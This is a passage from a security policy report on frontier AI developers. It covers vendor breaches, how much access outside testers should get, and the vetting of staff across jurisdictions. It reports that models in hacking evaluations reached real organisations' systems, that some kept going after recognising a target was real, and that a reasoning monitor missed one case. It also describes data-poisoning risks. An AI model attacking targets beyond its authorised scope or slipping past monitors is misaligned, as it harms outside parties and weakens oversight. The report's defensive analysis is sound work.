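The loss included personal data. The Next Web's *Meta freezes AI data work after breach puts training secrets at risk* (2026) mentions a class action covering more than 40,000 people. The developers had more reason to worry about what the files revealed about their training methods. An assignment to a Mercor expert shows which skills a developer is trying to improve, what it considers a good answer and how it grades answers. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues describe such knowledge as scattered through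 documents and conversations, and vendors hold some of those documents.

Mercor was also unusual in working for several rivals at once. Someone inside its systems could potentially compare the methods of OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta, while a dishonest OpenAI employee could take OpenAI's. None of the developers has published a list of what it lost, so it is unclear how much of this information the attackers got.

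An extortion group claimed to have taken about four terabytes of data from the vendor Mercor. If that is true, the group took twice as much data as a two-terabyte model contains. A developer's egress limits don't apply to a vendor's systems.

The security firm Halborn (2026) also warns that someone who knows how OpenAI collects its training data could poison that data more effectively by slipping in examples that teach a model bad behaviour. This could damage a model without the attacker using it or accessing its weights. Nobody has reported this happening after the Mercor breach.

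Mercor said it moved promptly to contain the breach and hired outside investigators. Meta suspended its work with the company, while OpenAI and Anthropic opened investigations. Suspending a vendor limits what it can lose next and gives other vendors a strong reason to improve, but it doesn't recover documents that have already leaked.

### Two breaches further from the models

In November 2025 an intruder copied data from Mixpanel, an analytics company that OpenAI used to track how people used the website for its API customers. The data included customers' names, email addresses, approximate locations and account numbers, but no conversations, passwords or keys. Mixpanel noticed the intrusion by 9 November but did not give OpenAI the affected data until 25 November. OpenAI announced the breach the next day, dropped Mixpanel and promised stricter security requirements for all its vendors.

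OpenAI could have avoided most of this exposure without any change at Mixpanel. A company can study how visitors use its website by giving each one a random number, so a thief who steals the data gets little more than a list of numbers. The stolen names and addresses are useful to a thief mainly for writing convincing fake messages to software developers, some of whom hold valuable keys.

In the Salesloft Drift breach of August 2025, intruders copied records from more than 700 organisations, by Google's estimate. Drift is a chat tool for sales teams, and its customers had given it standing permission to read their records at Salesforce, which stores customer data for other companies. The intruders stole the digital tokens that carried this permission, used them to copy records over about ten days, and searched the records for passwords and keys. The victims included security companies such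 as Cloudflare, which found 104 of its own access tokens in the stolen records and replaced them. Salesloft later learned that the intruders had been in its code since March.

No frontier developer has reported losing model secrets through Drift. The breach is still relevant because almost any ranking of vendors by risk would put a sales tool like Drift near the bottom, yet it had access to support records, which can contain passwords and anything else customers paste into a support request.

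### The five cases side by side

| Case | Vendor's role | Control that differed from the developer's own | Grade of access lost | Time to detection | Remedy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human-feedback platforms, May 2025 to April 2026 | Recruiting and screening people who chat with models | Biological classifiers and their records were off; vendors did the vetting | No new access; existing users of the models lacked one safeguard | About eleven months | Classifiers on; review of old transcripts; corrected risk rating |
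| Mythos Preview, April 2026 | Data labelling | A key worked on models outside the contractors' assignments | Using the model, before general release | Several weeks, through an outside tip | Access cut within 90 minutes; route closed the same day |
| Mercor, spring 2026 | Recruiting experts to produce training data | Mercor chose and checked its own software packages | Knowing internal details; also personal data | Hours for the library; about a week until Mercor confirmed the breach | Outside investigators; Meta suspended work |
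| Mixpanel, November 2025 | Website analytics | Customers' details sat on Mixpanel's systems, under its security | Customers' details only | Mixpanel knew by 9 November; OpenAI got the data 16 days later | OpenAI dropped Mixpanel and reviewed other vendors |
| Salesloft Drift, August 2025 | Chat tool for sales teams | Salesloft kept tokens that opened its customers' records | Business records, some containing passwords and keys | Under two weeks from the first copying; about five months from the first entry | Salesloft and Salesforce cancelled the tokens |

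In the last four cases, someone other than the affected customer first reported the problem. The State Department, by contrast, found the 2023 Microsoft intrusion in its own detailed logs. A developer rarely has logs like that from the companies that label its data or run its sales chat.

Developers also cause some security failures themselves. Anthropic's own flag switched off the classifiers, and no audit of a labelling firm would have found it. In the same spring, Anthropic accidentally published the source code of its programming tool Claude Code in a public software package. Halborn treats that leak as unrelated to the Mercor breach.

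Anthropic appears in three of the five cases, partly because it publishes more. The Next Web notes that no rival has released anything comparable about failures in its own safeguards. The cases therefore can't show which developer manages its vendors best, or how often such failures happen.

### Should vendors without weights meet the standard for weights?

Vendors and developers can reasonably argue that a labelling firm doesn't need the same strict security as everyone else, because it has no weights to guard. The five cases offer limited support for this. The intruders got no weights because, as far as anyone knows, the vendors had none. Fireworks AI, by contrast, hosted its customers' models and lost some incomplete ones. Keeping weights away from vendors is itself a security control, and it seems to have worked.

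A vendor's security can matter even when the vendor has no access to a model, because what leaks from one company can help an intruder at another. Halborn and Bloomberg's source both connect the Mercor breach to the later use of Mythos Preview. If they are right, a compromised software library in March helped a few hobbyists reach that restricted model in April, although neither the library nor Mercor had any access to it.

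The leak made the intrusion easier by helping the group work out where the model was, but it may not have been necessary, because people who follow unreleased models closely might have guessed the name anyway. The group also needed permission to use the model, which came from a contractor's access or from the stolen key. Without that permission, the right address would have led only to an error message.

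Drift is a clearer example of one theft leading to another, because the intruders searched the stolen records for keys to other systems. The Russian group that read Microsoft executives' email did the same with passwords that customers had sent. In such cases, the leaked text is enough by itself to give intruders access to the next system.

No intruder is publicly known to have reached a developer's weights through a vendor. An intruder who gained use of a model would still have to break into the machines that run it and get past the controls on weight access. Getting from use of the model to its weights is a little easier than usual with Mythos Preview, because it is good at finding security flaws and could help its user attack other systems, possibly including the developer's.

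Anthropic's extra security terms for vendors handling its data probably cover most labelling firms. Their requirements, which include a documented security programme, are a reasonable minimum. But an auditor who visits once a year would not have caught a library that was dangerous for a few hours, and would have had no reason to test Anthropic's classifiers.

The developer can take most of the measures that would have helped, and they don't require a sales-software company to become as secure as an AI laboratory. Anthropic would have found the gap on the first day if it had used a worker's account on each platform to send one test message that the classifiers should block. If each vendor's key works only for the models in its current assignment, it matters much less whether anyone can guess the next model's name. If a vendor's standing permission expires after an hour, a thief has at most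 an hour to use it.

Some vendors need sensitive material to do their work. A red-teaming firm has to know where a model is weak, and a company like Mercor has to know what its client wants the model to learn. RAND's rule for SL3, that suppliers who could access sensitive material should show security comparable to the developer's, makes sense for these firms even though they never see the weights. Applying it to every firm that employs some of the 50,000 people on the feedback platforms would be expensive. A developer could reduce the cost by giving the most revealing assignments to a few well-protected vendors and less sensitive work to the rest.

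## How much access can outside testers safely be given?

Data-labelling workers can do their jobs through a web page, but testers learn more the more access they have to a model. When a model refuses to help with a cyberattack, a tester needs a version with the safeguards off to find out whether it could have helped. Reading a model's internal reasoning, or examining the numbers inside it as it runs, can help testers find out whether it behaves well only because it has detected the test. All of this access is worth stealing or misusing, and each new tester adds a third-party environment to protect.

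The EU code of practice obliges signatories to protect their model weights, but also to give independent evaluators "sufficient access, information, time and resources". The code doesn't define "sufficient", though where appropriate it includes access to a model's internal components and to versions without safeguards.

Hurel, Glantz and Cuthbert (2026), in *Developing a Framework for Secure Third-Party Access to Frontier AI*, a paper for the London defence think tank RUSI, use a scale with three levels:

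| Level | What the tester gets | Nearest grade of access |
|---|---|---|
| AL1, "black-box" | Inputs, outputs and basic documentation | Using the model |
| AL2, "grey-box" | Also some internals, such as the probability of each possible next word, and often the ability to fine-tune | Using the model, with a partial view inside |
| AL3, "white-box" | Weights, internal calculations, training data and design documents | Holding a copy, unless the weights stay on the developer's machines |

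Using a model and holding its weights are less separate than the table suggests. In 2024, researchers at Google DeepMind and elsewhere recovered one complete layer of two older OpenAI models for under $20, using only the ordinary API and the probabilities it returned. One layer is far from a working copy, but a developer that offers AL2 access should expect some information about the weights to leak.

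The scale also measures how much a tester can see, not how much harm the model could do. Access to a model without safeguards counts as AL1 if the tester sees only its answers, yet if misused it could be far more dangerous than AL2 access to a model with safeguards.

### What went wrong at Irregular

Irregular, formerly Pattern Labs, tests unreleased models' hacking skills for several developers. In a typical "capture the flag" exercise, a model has to break into a made-up company's network and find a hidden piece of information. In 2026 Anthropic, OpenAI, Meta and Google each disclosed that a model had broken into real organisations' systems during tests at Irregular. The test machines were connected to the internet, though they were supposed to be offline. The models generally used simple methods such as guessing weak passwords, and mostly treated the real systems as part of the exercise.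 When models recognised that a target was real, some stopped and others carried on.

The number of incidents at Anthropic has changed. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), published on 30 July, describes a review of 141,006 evaluation runs that found three incidents across six runs. One incident involved four runs against the same target, and the other two involved a single run each. The earliest dated from April and had gone unnoticed for about three months.

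In August, while gathering transcripts for an independent review by METR, Anthropic found a set that its first search had missed. They contained a fourth incident, from January 2026. The current count is four incidents in seven runs, and the earliest went unnoticed for more than six months. Anthropic then searched about 481 million transcripts, including many from training and from tests unrelated to hacking. An initial scan flagged 9.2 million for signs of internet access. Claude reviewed those and found the same four incidents and no others as serious.

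| Developer | When it happened | What the models reached | How the developer learned | When it became public |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | From January 2026 | Several organisations' systems, in four incidents | Its own review | 30 July; the fourth in September |
| Google | May | Three companies' systems | Irregular, in late July | 18 September |
| Meta | Early July | One company's systems, including a database that the model changed | Irregular | 5 August |
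| OpenAI | No date given | One real website | Irregular, on 29 July | 4 August |

OpenAI had three separate incidents that summer. In the best known, its models escaped from a test environment and broke into Hugging Face. That incident did not involve Irregular, but it prompted Anthropic to start its review. OpenAI (2026) disclosed the other two together on 4 August. One was at Irregular, the same vendor as in Anthropic's case, and the other was at the UK AI Security Institute.

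*Israeli AI testing startup makes CNBC headlines* (Globes, 2026) reports that Irregular told CNBC the cases at Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta came from one problem in its test environment, which Anthropic had found first. Irregular later said Google's case had the same cause. One vendor's mistake affected four rival developers, as at Mercor, and the other three learned about it only because Anthropic had looked.

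### Whose job was it to check?

Reuters' *Meta says AI hacked company after evaluation misconfiguration* (2026) reported that Meta attributed its incident to an error by its testing partner. The Office of Senator Blunt Rochester (2026), however, wrote to Meta that the incident raised fundamental questions about the company's own containment, monitoring and rules for reducing safeguards. Anthropic attributed its own incident to a misunderstanding with Irregular, and said it was approaching the fixes as if it alone were responsible.

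*Google is the latest AI lab with a security testing mishap* (Sabin, 2026) cites a source who said the developers and Irregular had not fully agreed on procedures and safeguards. According to the source, Irregular's evaluations typically had internet access, and it was unclear how each side expected them to run. If that is right, the word "misconfiguration" makes the problem sound more like a technician's mistake than it was. Anthropic told its models they had no internet access, and apparently neither it nor Irregular had made sure this was true.

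Irregular accepts part of the blame. It says in *Addressing Recent Incidents* that it believed the name of a fictional target belonged to no real organisation, but through human oversight the name matched a real domain. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google all describe this kind of mix-up. In November Dan Lahav, Irregular's chief executive, said that the isolation controls had not been configured for the tests and that Irregular fixed this the same day. Lahav also cited time pressure, according to EconoTimes' *Irregular CEO Says Setup Error Gave AI Tests Internet Access* (2026). The incidents ran from January to July, so a single rushed test would not explain them all.

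CTech reported that Irregular also put the rate at fewer than one in 10,000 advanced simulations, usually after hundreds of steps. Anthropic's first count was six runs in 141,006, or about one in 23,500. Spot checks are nearly useless at such a low rate. Anthropic generally reviewed only a sample of transcripts afterwards, and a random 1 per cent sample would have had about a 6 per cent chance of including any of the six. Trying to open an outside website from the test machine before the first run would have exposed the fault immediately. Live monitoring would also have had time to work, since Anthropic's affected runs each lasted between 10 and 34 hours.

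None of the developers reported that Irregular held or lost any weights, and Anthropic says its external evaluations go through its API. But if Irregular had held a copy of a model, the same fault could have let a thief send the weights out through a connection that neither company knew about.

Lahav also co-wrote RAND's *Securing AI Model Weights*, so ignorance is an unlikely explanation for what happened at Irregular. A developer can reasonably conclude that a partner's expertise is no substitute for checking the partner's systems. What happened doesn't show that Irregular would guard weights badly, and it doesn't discredit RAND's Security Levels, because anyone can check the arguments for them.

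The incidents don't seem to have hurt Irregular commercially. Its other founder, Omer Nevo (not the Nevo who led RAND's study), said in Globes' *Israel’s Irregular at center of tech giants’ hacking storm* (2026) that the company had lost no clients and that its client relationships had grown stronger. That may be because few companies can do this work, in which case a developer can't easily threaten to switch to another tester.

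### Anthropic's new requirements for testers

Anthropic paused outside hacking tests of its unreleased models after the incidents. In Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), published on 31 August, the company announced that it had resumed them under new rules. It had asked every organisation that tests unreleased models with reduced cyber safeguards to commit to these practices:

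1. *Isolation.* Hacking tests run in a sandbox, a sealed-off computing environment, with no internet access by default. The only outside connection goes to the model's API, and the keys for it stay outside the sandbox. The tester verifies this before every evaluation.
2. *A trial run.* The tester first has the model look for ways out of the sandbox, under close human supervision and ideally inside a second sandbox. The tester also confirms that the exercise has a solution, because a model that can't reach its assigned target tends to look for another one.
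3. *Clear limits.* Each prompt states which targets and actions are allowed. It gives instructions, such as not to use the internet, instead of claims that there is no internet.
4. *Live monitoring.* A monitor follows the model's reasoning, actions and network traffic. If the model goes out of bounds, the monitor alerts a person and ends the exercise.

If a test needs the internet, Anthropic and the tester work out whether they can reliably detect and stop a model that goes too far. The rules don't apply to customers who use models with their normal safeguards.

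The first rule alone would have prevented all four incidents. The fourth rule needs the network traffic as well as the model's reasoning. Anthropic's new monitors for reviewing a model's written reasoning after the fact missed one of the three incidents it studied closely, because the reasoning led the monitor to treat everything as simulated. Anthropic's new live monitors caught this behaviour reliably.

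Anthropic follows the same practices in its own tests, so here it and its partners share one baseline. That baseline covers keeping a model contained during hacking tests, but not how testers vet their staff or store what they learn about an unreleased model. Anthropic first called the rules "best practices" and later "requirements that third-party partners must meet", but it announced no inspections or penalties to enforce them.

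Two days after the announcement, US Representative Greg Casar told Anthropic that its reply to his earlier questions was insufficient. Casar (2026) asked which models, dates and kinds of test the 141,006 runs covered, and whether the three incidents were the only ones. He asked whether anyone at Anthropic or Irregular had noticed unusual outgoing traffic before 23 July, whether network logs existed, and who was responsible for reviewing them. He also asked what had happened to the unreleased research model involved in one incident, and when Anthropic would publish a full report including METR's findings.

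Anthropic has since disclosed the fourth incident, which answers the question about further incidents. The questions about logs matter most for how a developer manages its partners. Anthropic had already conceded in July that both companies could have reviewed network logs more thoroughly, which suggests that some logs existed but nobody was responsible for reading them.

### RUSI's proposals

Hurel and colleagues published their proposals in May 2026, before anyone had disclosed the incidents at Irregular. They consulted 39 experts, including some from frontier developers. Google supported the project, and Omer Nevo took part.

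They name seven risks of giving outsiders access:

- theft of the model
- reconstruction of its capabilities
- manipulation of the model
- bypassing of its safeguards
- accidental exposure
- stolen login details
- access that outlasts the job

A matrix then rates the severity of each risk for six kinds of access, from sending queries to reaching the computing infrastructure. Under equal resistance, a tester who only sends queries would therefore not need the same controls as one who can see training data.

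For each risk, Hurel and colleagues propose technical, procedural or contractual measures and assign them to the developer, the tester or both. Agreeing on who does what would have helped at Irregular, where each side seems to have relied on the other. But none of the seven headings obviously covers a model that leaves the test environment and attacks strangers. The list mainly covers what people might do to or with a model.

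The paper also calls for common names for levels of access, shared security standards, and regular updates as threats change. Shared standards would help a company like Irregular, which otherwise has to satisfy at least four developers' separate rules. But the proposals are not binding, and developers' access policies still vary widely.

### How the UK and US institutes get access

The UK AI Security Institute assessed 30 models between 2023 and 2025. The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation also tests models before release and has concentrated on national security since 2025. Its agreements with developers are voluntary, so each developer can decide how much access to give. In September 2025 Anthropic said it had given both institutes access to systems ranging from models without safeguards to fully protected ones, along with details of how the safeguards worked. The institutes don't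 need a copy of the weights for access this deep.

A government institute can also lose control of a test. On 25 July 2026 the UK institute began a hacking exercise in which it deliberately gave models internet access and turned off their cyber safeguards. It listed which systems were in and out of bounds, but did not explain how the models could use the internet. It later identified 19 events in which models went beyond the exercise. Two involved OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, and the other 17 involved another developer's models.

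The institute's security monitoring detected unusual data transfers on 28 July, and staff contained the activity within about an hour. They had opened the connection themselves, so they had more reason than Irregular to watch it. Still, three days is far better than three months or more, and the institute found the problem without an outside tip.

### Where should the testing happen?

A developer and a tester have to decide where to keep the weights, where to run the sandbox in which the model acts, and where to keep the tester's questions. These can be in different places.

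Testing *on the developer's premises* suits the deepest access, because the developer makes no new copy of the weights. The tester's staff visit, or the tester sends code that the developer runs on its own machines. Anthropic's study of its incidents is a good example of what this access can add. In July the company inferred, largely from the models' written reasoning, that the models had believed the targets were simulated. It then reran parts of the transcripts with altered evidence, examined the models' internal calculations, and decided that their reasoning had been biased towards that conclusion. A tester limited to ordinary inputs and outputs could not have done most of this.

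Recording a model's internal calculations also produces a lot of data. Suppose a model has 100 layers, each of which passes on 12,000 numbers at two bytes each. Recording these numbers for a single word takes about 2.4 megabytes, so the limit of five megabytes a second that could carry 25,000 conversations would let out the calculations for about two words a second. It is more practical to analyse the calculations where the weights are stored and send out only the results.

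The main drawback of this arrangement is that the tester loses independence. The developer could see the test questions and prepare the next model for them, and it controls the machines that produce the results. The developer also has to let outsiders into a building or network that it is trying to close off.

Testing on the tester's own systems usually means that the tester runs the sandbox and questions while the model stays behind the developer's API. This keeps the weights with the developer and the questions private, but the developer depends on a sandbox it doesn't run, and at Irregular that sandbox failed. Sending the tester a copy of the weights is much riskier. To hold a copy at SL3 or SL4, Irregular, which has about 50 employees, would need all the guards, sweeps and staff screening that RAND recommends for those levels. If it fell short, then by RAND's logic the developer's own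 Security Level would fall too.

A *shared protected facility* would be a neutral, secure site used by several developers and testers. Statistics offices already do something similar. Britain's Office for National Statistics, for example, lets accredited researchers analyse confidential records in a secure environment and checks their results before releasing them. With confidential computing, a shared facility could in principle hide the weights from the tester and the test questions from the developer. No frontier developer appears to use one yet. The facility would be expensive and require another copy of each model. Storing several developers' weights together would also give states good reason to attack it, and a fault would affect everyone who used it.

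| Arrangement | New copy of the weights? | Deepest practical access | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Developer's premises | No | AL3 | The developer can watch and influence the test |
| Tester's systems, through the API | No | AL2, including models without safeguards | The developer depends on the tester's sandbox |
| Tester's systems, with the weights | Yes | AL3 | A small company must match the developer's security |
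| Shared protected facility | Yes | AL3 | High cost; one site becomes a target for everyone's weights |

Testers can keep running most tests from their own systems through an API, even with the safeguards off, provided the developer inspects the sandbox rather than relying on the tester's assurances. For now, testers should run tests that need the weights on the developer's premises, and the staff who train the models should not see the testers' questions. A shared facility would make sense if many testers regularly needed AL3 access and its owner could protect it at least as well as the developers protect their own sites.

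## Can staff and contractors in every country be vetted and monitored alike?

A developer can keep testers and data labellers away from its weights, but some of its own staff need access. They may work in San Francisco, Munich or Bengaluru, where laws differ on whether an employer may see a criminal record or read an employee's messages, so vetting and monitoring can't be identical in every office. How much this matters depends on which controls catch insiders. The five cases below give some idea, though none involves stolen weights.

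### Two engineers and two signed promises

Linwei Ding joined Google in 2019 and worked on the software that runs its AI data centres. According to the US Department of Justice's *Indictment* (2024), he uploaded more than 500 confidential files to a personal account between May 2022 and May 2023. The trial evidence covered more than 2,000 pages about Google's AI chips and the software that joins thousands of them into one supercomputer.

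Google had guards, badges, two-factor login and a log of file transfers. It also limited sensitive documents to staff who needed them for their work, and Ding was one of them. He copied text into the Apple Notes app on his work laptop, turned the notes into PDFs and uploaded them, which helped him avoid immediate detection. According to The Wire China, he had taken copious notes in that app since his first day, so the copying may not have looked odd.

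Google noticed a further upload in December 2023. On 8 December Ding told an investigator that he had wanted a record of his own work, and signed a statement that he had destroyed every copy. According to the US Department of Justice's *Former Google Engineer Found Guilty of Economic Espionage*, he downloaded the stolen files to his own computer less than two weeks before he resigned on 26 December, so he must have done this after signing. Three days after his resignation, Google learned that he had presented himself to investors in Beijing as the head of an AI start-up. It then locked his laptop, searched his old network activity and found the earlier uploads, 19 months after the first.

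A colleague had also scanned Ding's badge at the office on three days that December while Ding was in China, according to Law360's *Ex-Google Software Engineer Stole AI Secrets, Feds Say*. Google had a system that raised an alert when someone logged in from one place and badged in at another. The system would presumably miss an employee who didn't log in that day or who disguised his location.

A jury convicted Ding on all 14 counts in January 2026. In August the judge threw out the seven espionage counts because the evidence did not show that Ding knew or intended that his actions would benefit the Chinese government (MLex, *Former Google engineer Ding acquitted of economic espionage by US judge*, 2026). The seven convictions for stealing trade secrets stand. His sentence is 12 months minus one day in prison, two years of supervised release and repayment of more than $189,000, according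 to Business Today's *Ex-Google engineer booked for stealing secret AI chip technology for Chinese startup* (2026). He is appealing.

Ding's case mainly tests need-to-know access and logging. Need-to-know access limited what he could take, but it can't stop someone from taking what he needs for his job. Google's logs already held the evidence, and Google found it when someone had a reason to look.

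The claims about the other engineer, Xuechen Li, are still allegations. xAI's *Complaint* (2025) accuses Li, one of its first 20 or so engineers, of copying confidential files from his work laptop to a personal system on 25 July 2025. On the same day he received the last of about $7 million from selling company shares. He resigned on 28 July, having accepted a job at OpenAI, and on his last day signed a certificate that he had returned everything. xAI says it found the copying on 11 August, in a routine review of security logs, even though Li had renamed and compressed the files and deleted logs from his own machine. It also says he admitted this in writing with his lawyer present.

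A judge issued a restraining order against Li in September 2025, and Bloomberg Law's *Accused X.AI Code Thief Faces Civil Order, Criminal Probe* (2025) describes a possible criminal case. xAI also sued OpenAI for allegedly encouraging the theft. In June 2026, a judge dismissed that suit for the second time and did not let xAI amend it again, according to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Again Defeats X.AI Trade Secrets Suit Over Code, Ex-Staff* (2026). The ruling was about OpenAI's conduct and did not decide whether Li took anything.

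If xAI's account is right, it found the copying in 17 days, far sooner than the 19 months Google took. But Li had left ten days before anyone read the logs. A check on the day he resigned could have caught the copying while he still had a company laptop and a reason to cooperate. Both companies instead accepted a signed promise, which helps in court afterwards but doesn't detect copying by someone willing to lie.

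### Bribes at Twitter and Coinbase

Ahmad Abouammo managed Twitter's relations with media figures in the Middle East. The US Department of Justice says he began taking bribes from a Saudi official as early as December 2014. He received an expensive watch and hundreds of thousands of dollars in return for confidential details about Saudi dissidents' accounts, according to the appeals court opinion in the US Supreme Court's *Joint Appendix* (2026).

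Prosecutors accused a second employee, the engineer Ali Alzabarah, of looking up more than 6,000 accounts for Saudi Arabia between May and November 2015. Twitter confronted him that December, reportedly after a tip from Western intelligence officials. He flew to Saudi Arabia the next day and has never stood trial in the United States.

A jury convicted Abouammo in 2022, and he received 42 months in prison. An appeals court upheld the convictions in December 2024 but ordered a new sentence. In June 2026 the Supreme Court overturned his conviction for obstructing the investigation, because prosecutors had tried him for it in the wrong state (Raymond (2026), in *US Supreme Court overturns ex-Twitter employee’s obstruction conviction in Saudi spy case*). That decision didn't concern whether he had worked for Saudi Arabia.

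The Twitter case is the clearest failure of need-to-know access among the five. An engineer who kept the service running had no reason to read dissidents' phone numbers and email addresses, yet Twitter's systems let him do so thousands of times. Vetting at hiring would probably not have helped, since the Saudi official recruited Abouammo after Twitter had hired him.

Criminals bribed customer-support agents outside the United States to copy customer records from Coinbase, a cryptocurrency exchange. Coinbase said the breach began on 26 December 2024 and affected 69,461 people. The agents took names, addresses, images of identity documents and account histories, but no passwords or keys. On 11 May 2025 the criminals demanded $20 million to keep quiet. Coinbase refused, offered the same sum as a reward for information, and estimated that the breach would cost it $180 million to $400 million.

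Coinbase told US regulators that its monitoring had caught agents reading records without a business reason, and that it had dismissed them. It recognised these incidents as a single campaign only when an extortion email arrived. Reuters reported in June 2025 that part of the breach involved a worker in India at the outsourcing company TaskUs, whose colleagues had caught her photographing her screen with her own phone that January. In December 2025 Coinbase's chief executive announced that Indian police had arrested a former support agent.

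Pay and working conditions probably mattered here. Customers suing TaskUs allege that the criminals paid $200 per photograph, and a support agent at an Indian outsourcing firm commonly earns a few hundred dollars a month. Coinbase said it would open a support centre in the United States. Hiring there raises the price of a bribe, but Abouammo also took bribes while working for a San Francisco company. Showing each agent only the record of the customer on the line, and keeping phones out of the room, would protect customers whether the agents work in India or the United States.

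### Applicants who were someone else

North Korea sends technical workers to get remote jobs under false identities, mainly to earn money for the government. Christina Chapman, an Arizona woman, was sentenced to 102 months in prison in July 2025 for helping them. She kept employers' laptops at her home so that the workers appeared to be in the United States. The scheme used 68 stolen identities, involved 309 US companies and brought in more than $17 million.

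Most of these workers wanted wages, but some also took data. In June 2025 US prosecutors described a scheme in which someone abroad accessed export-controlled files at a Californian defence contractor that develops AI-powered equipment. By then the government had searched 29 suspected "laptop farms" like Chapman's in 16 states.

KnowBe4, a company that sells security training, published an account in July 2024 of hiring a software engineer for its internal AI team. The candidate passed four video interviews, and also passed a background check because it was run on a real American whose identity the candidate was using. The new hire's laptop began loading malware as soon as it was switched on. KnowBe4's security software raised an alarm, and staff cut off the machine the same evening.

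These cases test identity checks. A background check shows whether a named person has a clean history, so it is useless if the applicant is not that person. The fraud also exploits employers' preference for applicants who look local. Handing over the laptop and checking documents in person would stop most of it, though this would require some travel.

AI developers face the same problem. Anthropic warned in its stock-market filing that it has been a target of "individuals seeking employment under false identities" and that it expects this to continue, as quoted in *OpenAI reportedly hires from the CIA as foreign spies target AI labs* (Constantin, 2026).

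### Controls that cost nothing extra abroad

Some controls work through the developer's own systems and apply to every account, whether the user is an employee or a contractor. These include need-to-know limits, access logs and permissions that expire after an hour. Once a developer has built them for San Francisco, extending them to an engineer in Bengaluru takes almost no extra work.

Two-person approval is nearly as cheap, but a second person has to be awake to approve the request. San Francisco and Bengaluru are more than 12 hours apart, so a developer may prefer an approver in the same office. That is risky because people do favours for colleagues, as the person who scanned Ding's badge did. An approver at another site who doesn't know the engineer is less convenient but harder to persuade.

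None of the five cases tested two-person approval directly, and it wouldn't suit most of what the insiders took. For example, nobody could have approved every document Ding opened in a working day. Two-person approval suits model weights much better, because an engineer seldom has a good reason to make a full copy.

Identity checks, visits by security staff and decent pay cost money in each new location. Checks that require government records or the employee's consent vary most, because each country has its own rules.

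### What the law allows

In the European Union, Article 10 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) lets a private company process data about criminal convictions only where EU or national law authorises it and provides safeguards. An employee's consent is usually not enough, because regulators doubt that people can freely refuse their employer. The United Kingdom kept the same article after leaving the EU.

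These are the main rules in five places where frontier developers have offices:

| Place | Criminal records | Monitoring | Consent of staff representatives | Choosing by nationality |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| California | Only after a conditional offer, and the employer must weigh the record against the job (Government Code § 12952). An agency's report needs notice and written permission (Fair Credit Reporting Act). | Broadly allowed on company systems, with notice (Electronic Communications Privacy Act; California Consumer Privacy Act). | No works councils. A union may have a right to bargain (National Labor Relations Act). | Unlawful by national origin (Civil Rights Act, Title VII). Also unlawful by citizenship for citizens, refugees and many permanent residents, unless a law or government contract requires it (8 U.S.C. § 1324b). |
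| United Kingdom | A basic check shows unspent convictions. Fuller checks are only for listed jobs (Rehabilitation of Offenders Act 1974 and its 1975 Exceptions Order; Data Protection Act 2018). | Must be necessary and proportionate, and staff should normally know about it (UK GDPR; Investigatory Powers Act 2016). | Not needed, though some employers must consult (Information and Consultation of Employees Regulations 2004). | Unlawful (Equality Act 2010, s. 9), with a narrow exception for national security (s. 192). |
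| Germany | Only convictions relevant to the job (GDPR Art. 10 and labour-court rulings). The candidate requests the certificate (Federal Central Criminal Register Act, § 30). | Must be necessary and proportionate. Covert monitoring generally needs a concrete suspicion (GDPR; Federal Data Protection Act, § 26). | Needed for technology that can monitor staff, if there is a works council (Works Constitution Act, § 87(1) no. 6). | Unlawful for EU citizens (Regulation 492/2011). For others it may be indirect ethnic discrimination (General Equal Treatment Act, §§ 1 and 3). |
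| India | No general ban. Employers use police verification and searches of court records. | Broadly allowed. The new data law lists preventing corporate espionage as a legitimate purpose (Digital Personal Data Protection Act 2023, s. 7(i), due to apply from May 2027). | Not needed. | No general ban for private employers. The constitution's equality rules mainly bind the state (Arts. 14 to 16). |
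| Japan | Needs the candidate's consent (Act on the Protection of Personal Information, Art. 20). The police don't issue certificates for ordinary domestic hiring. | Allowed for a stated purpose, with rules that staff know (the same act and its official guidance). | Not needed, but the employer must hear staff representatives before changing work rules (Labour Standards Act, Art. 90). | Unlawful in pay and conditions (Labour Standards Act, Art. 3), though courts have not applied this to hiring. |

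Employers may lawfully log access to weights in all five countries. The countries differ more on how far an employer may look into someone's past and private messages. The European Court of Human Rights set limits for its member states in *Bărbulescu v. Romania* (2017), where a company had read an engineer's private messages. The court required judges to consider whether the employer had warned staff, how far it had intruded and whether a less intrusive method would have worked.

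Germany requires the most procedure. Staff in a workplace with at least five employees can elect a works council, which has a say over any technology capable of monitoring them, even if the company bought it for another purpose or runs it from California. If the two sides can't agree, a conciliation board decides. The council can therefore delay a monitoring system for months, but it can't block every system indefinitely. It may also improve the system, for example by insisting that two people jointly open an individual's logs.

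A company that breaks these rules may be unable to use the evidence it collects. In 2017 Germany's Federal Labour Court considered the case of a web developer whose employer had dismissed him after secretly recorded keystrokes showed that he did private work in office hours. The court refused to use the recordings because the employer had no concrete suspicion when it began recording, and ruled the dismissal invalid.

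In a German office with a works council, Anthropic would need the council's agreement to carry out its plan to log critical development work and have AI search the logs for insider threats. The EU's AI Act also classes AI that monitors and evaluates workers' behaviour as high-risk, which brings further duties. An AI that looks for unusual copying of weights would be easier to defend than one that scores each employee's loyalty.

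The EU code of practice includes background checks, but a voluntary code probably isn't the kind of law that Article 10 requires. A signatory still needs a basis in national law for the checks, and German law provides a rather narrow one.

In almost every country, a private company cannot follow RAND's SL4 recommendation to vet people to US government standard. Governments generally reserve security clearances for people who need classified information or hold designated sensitive posts. A developer can't get one for an engineer just because its weights are valuable, whether the engineer works in the US or abroad.

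### Does national culture predict who follows security rules?

A manager who can't run the same checks everywhere may assume that staff in some countries are more careful or honest than staff in others. Researchers have looked for such differences, usually with the psychologist Geert Hofstede's cultural dimensions, which rank countries on traits such as deference to authority.

Hovav and D'Arcy (2012) surveyed about 360 computer users in the United States and about as many in South Korea about hypothetical cases of computer misuse. Some security measures deterred people more in one country than in the other, and the effects of age and gender also differed between the countries. This suggests that training may need adapting. The study can't show that culture caused the difference, because the two countries also differ in their laws, employers and job security. It also relied on what people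 said they would do, and few people admit in a survey that they would steal.

Much larger reviews suggest that culture is a weak guide to individuals. Taras, Kirkman and Steel (2010) combined 598 studies covering more than 200,000 people and found an average correlation of about 0.18 between cultural values and workplace outcomes, which means those values explain about 3 per cent of the variation between people. In 2016 the same researchers reported, from 558 studies, that roughly 80 per cent of the variation in cultural values lies within countries. An employee's nationality is therefore a poor predictor of their values, and an even poorer predictor of their conduct.

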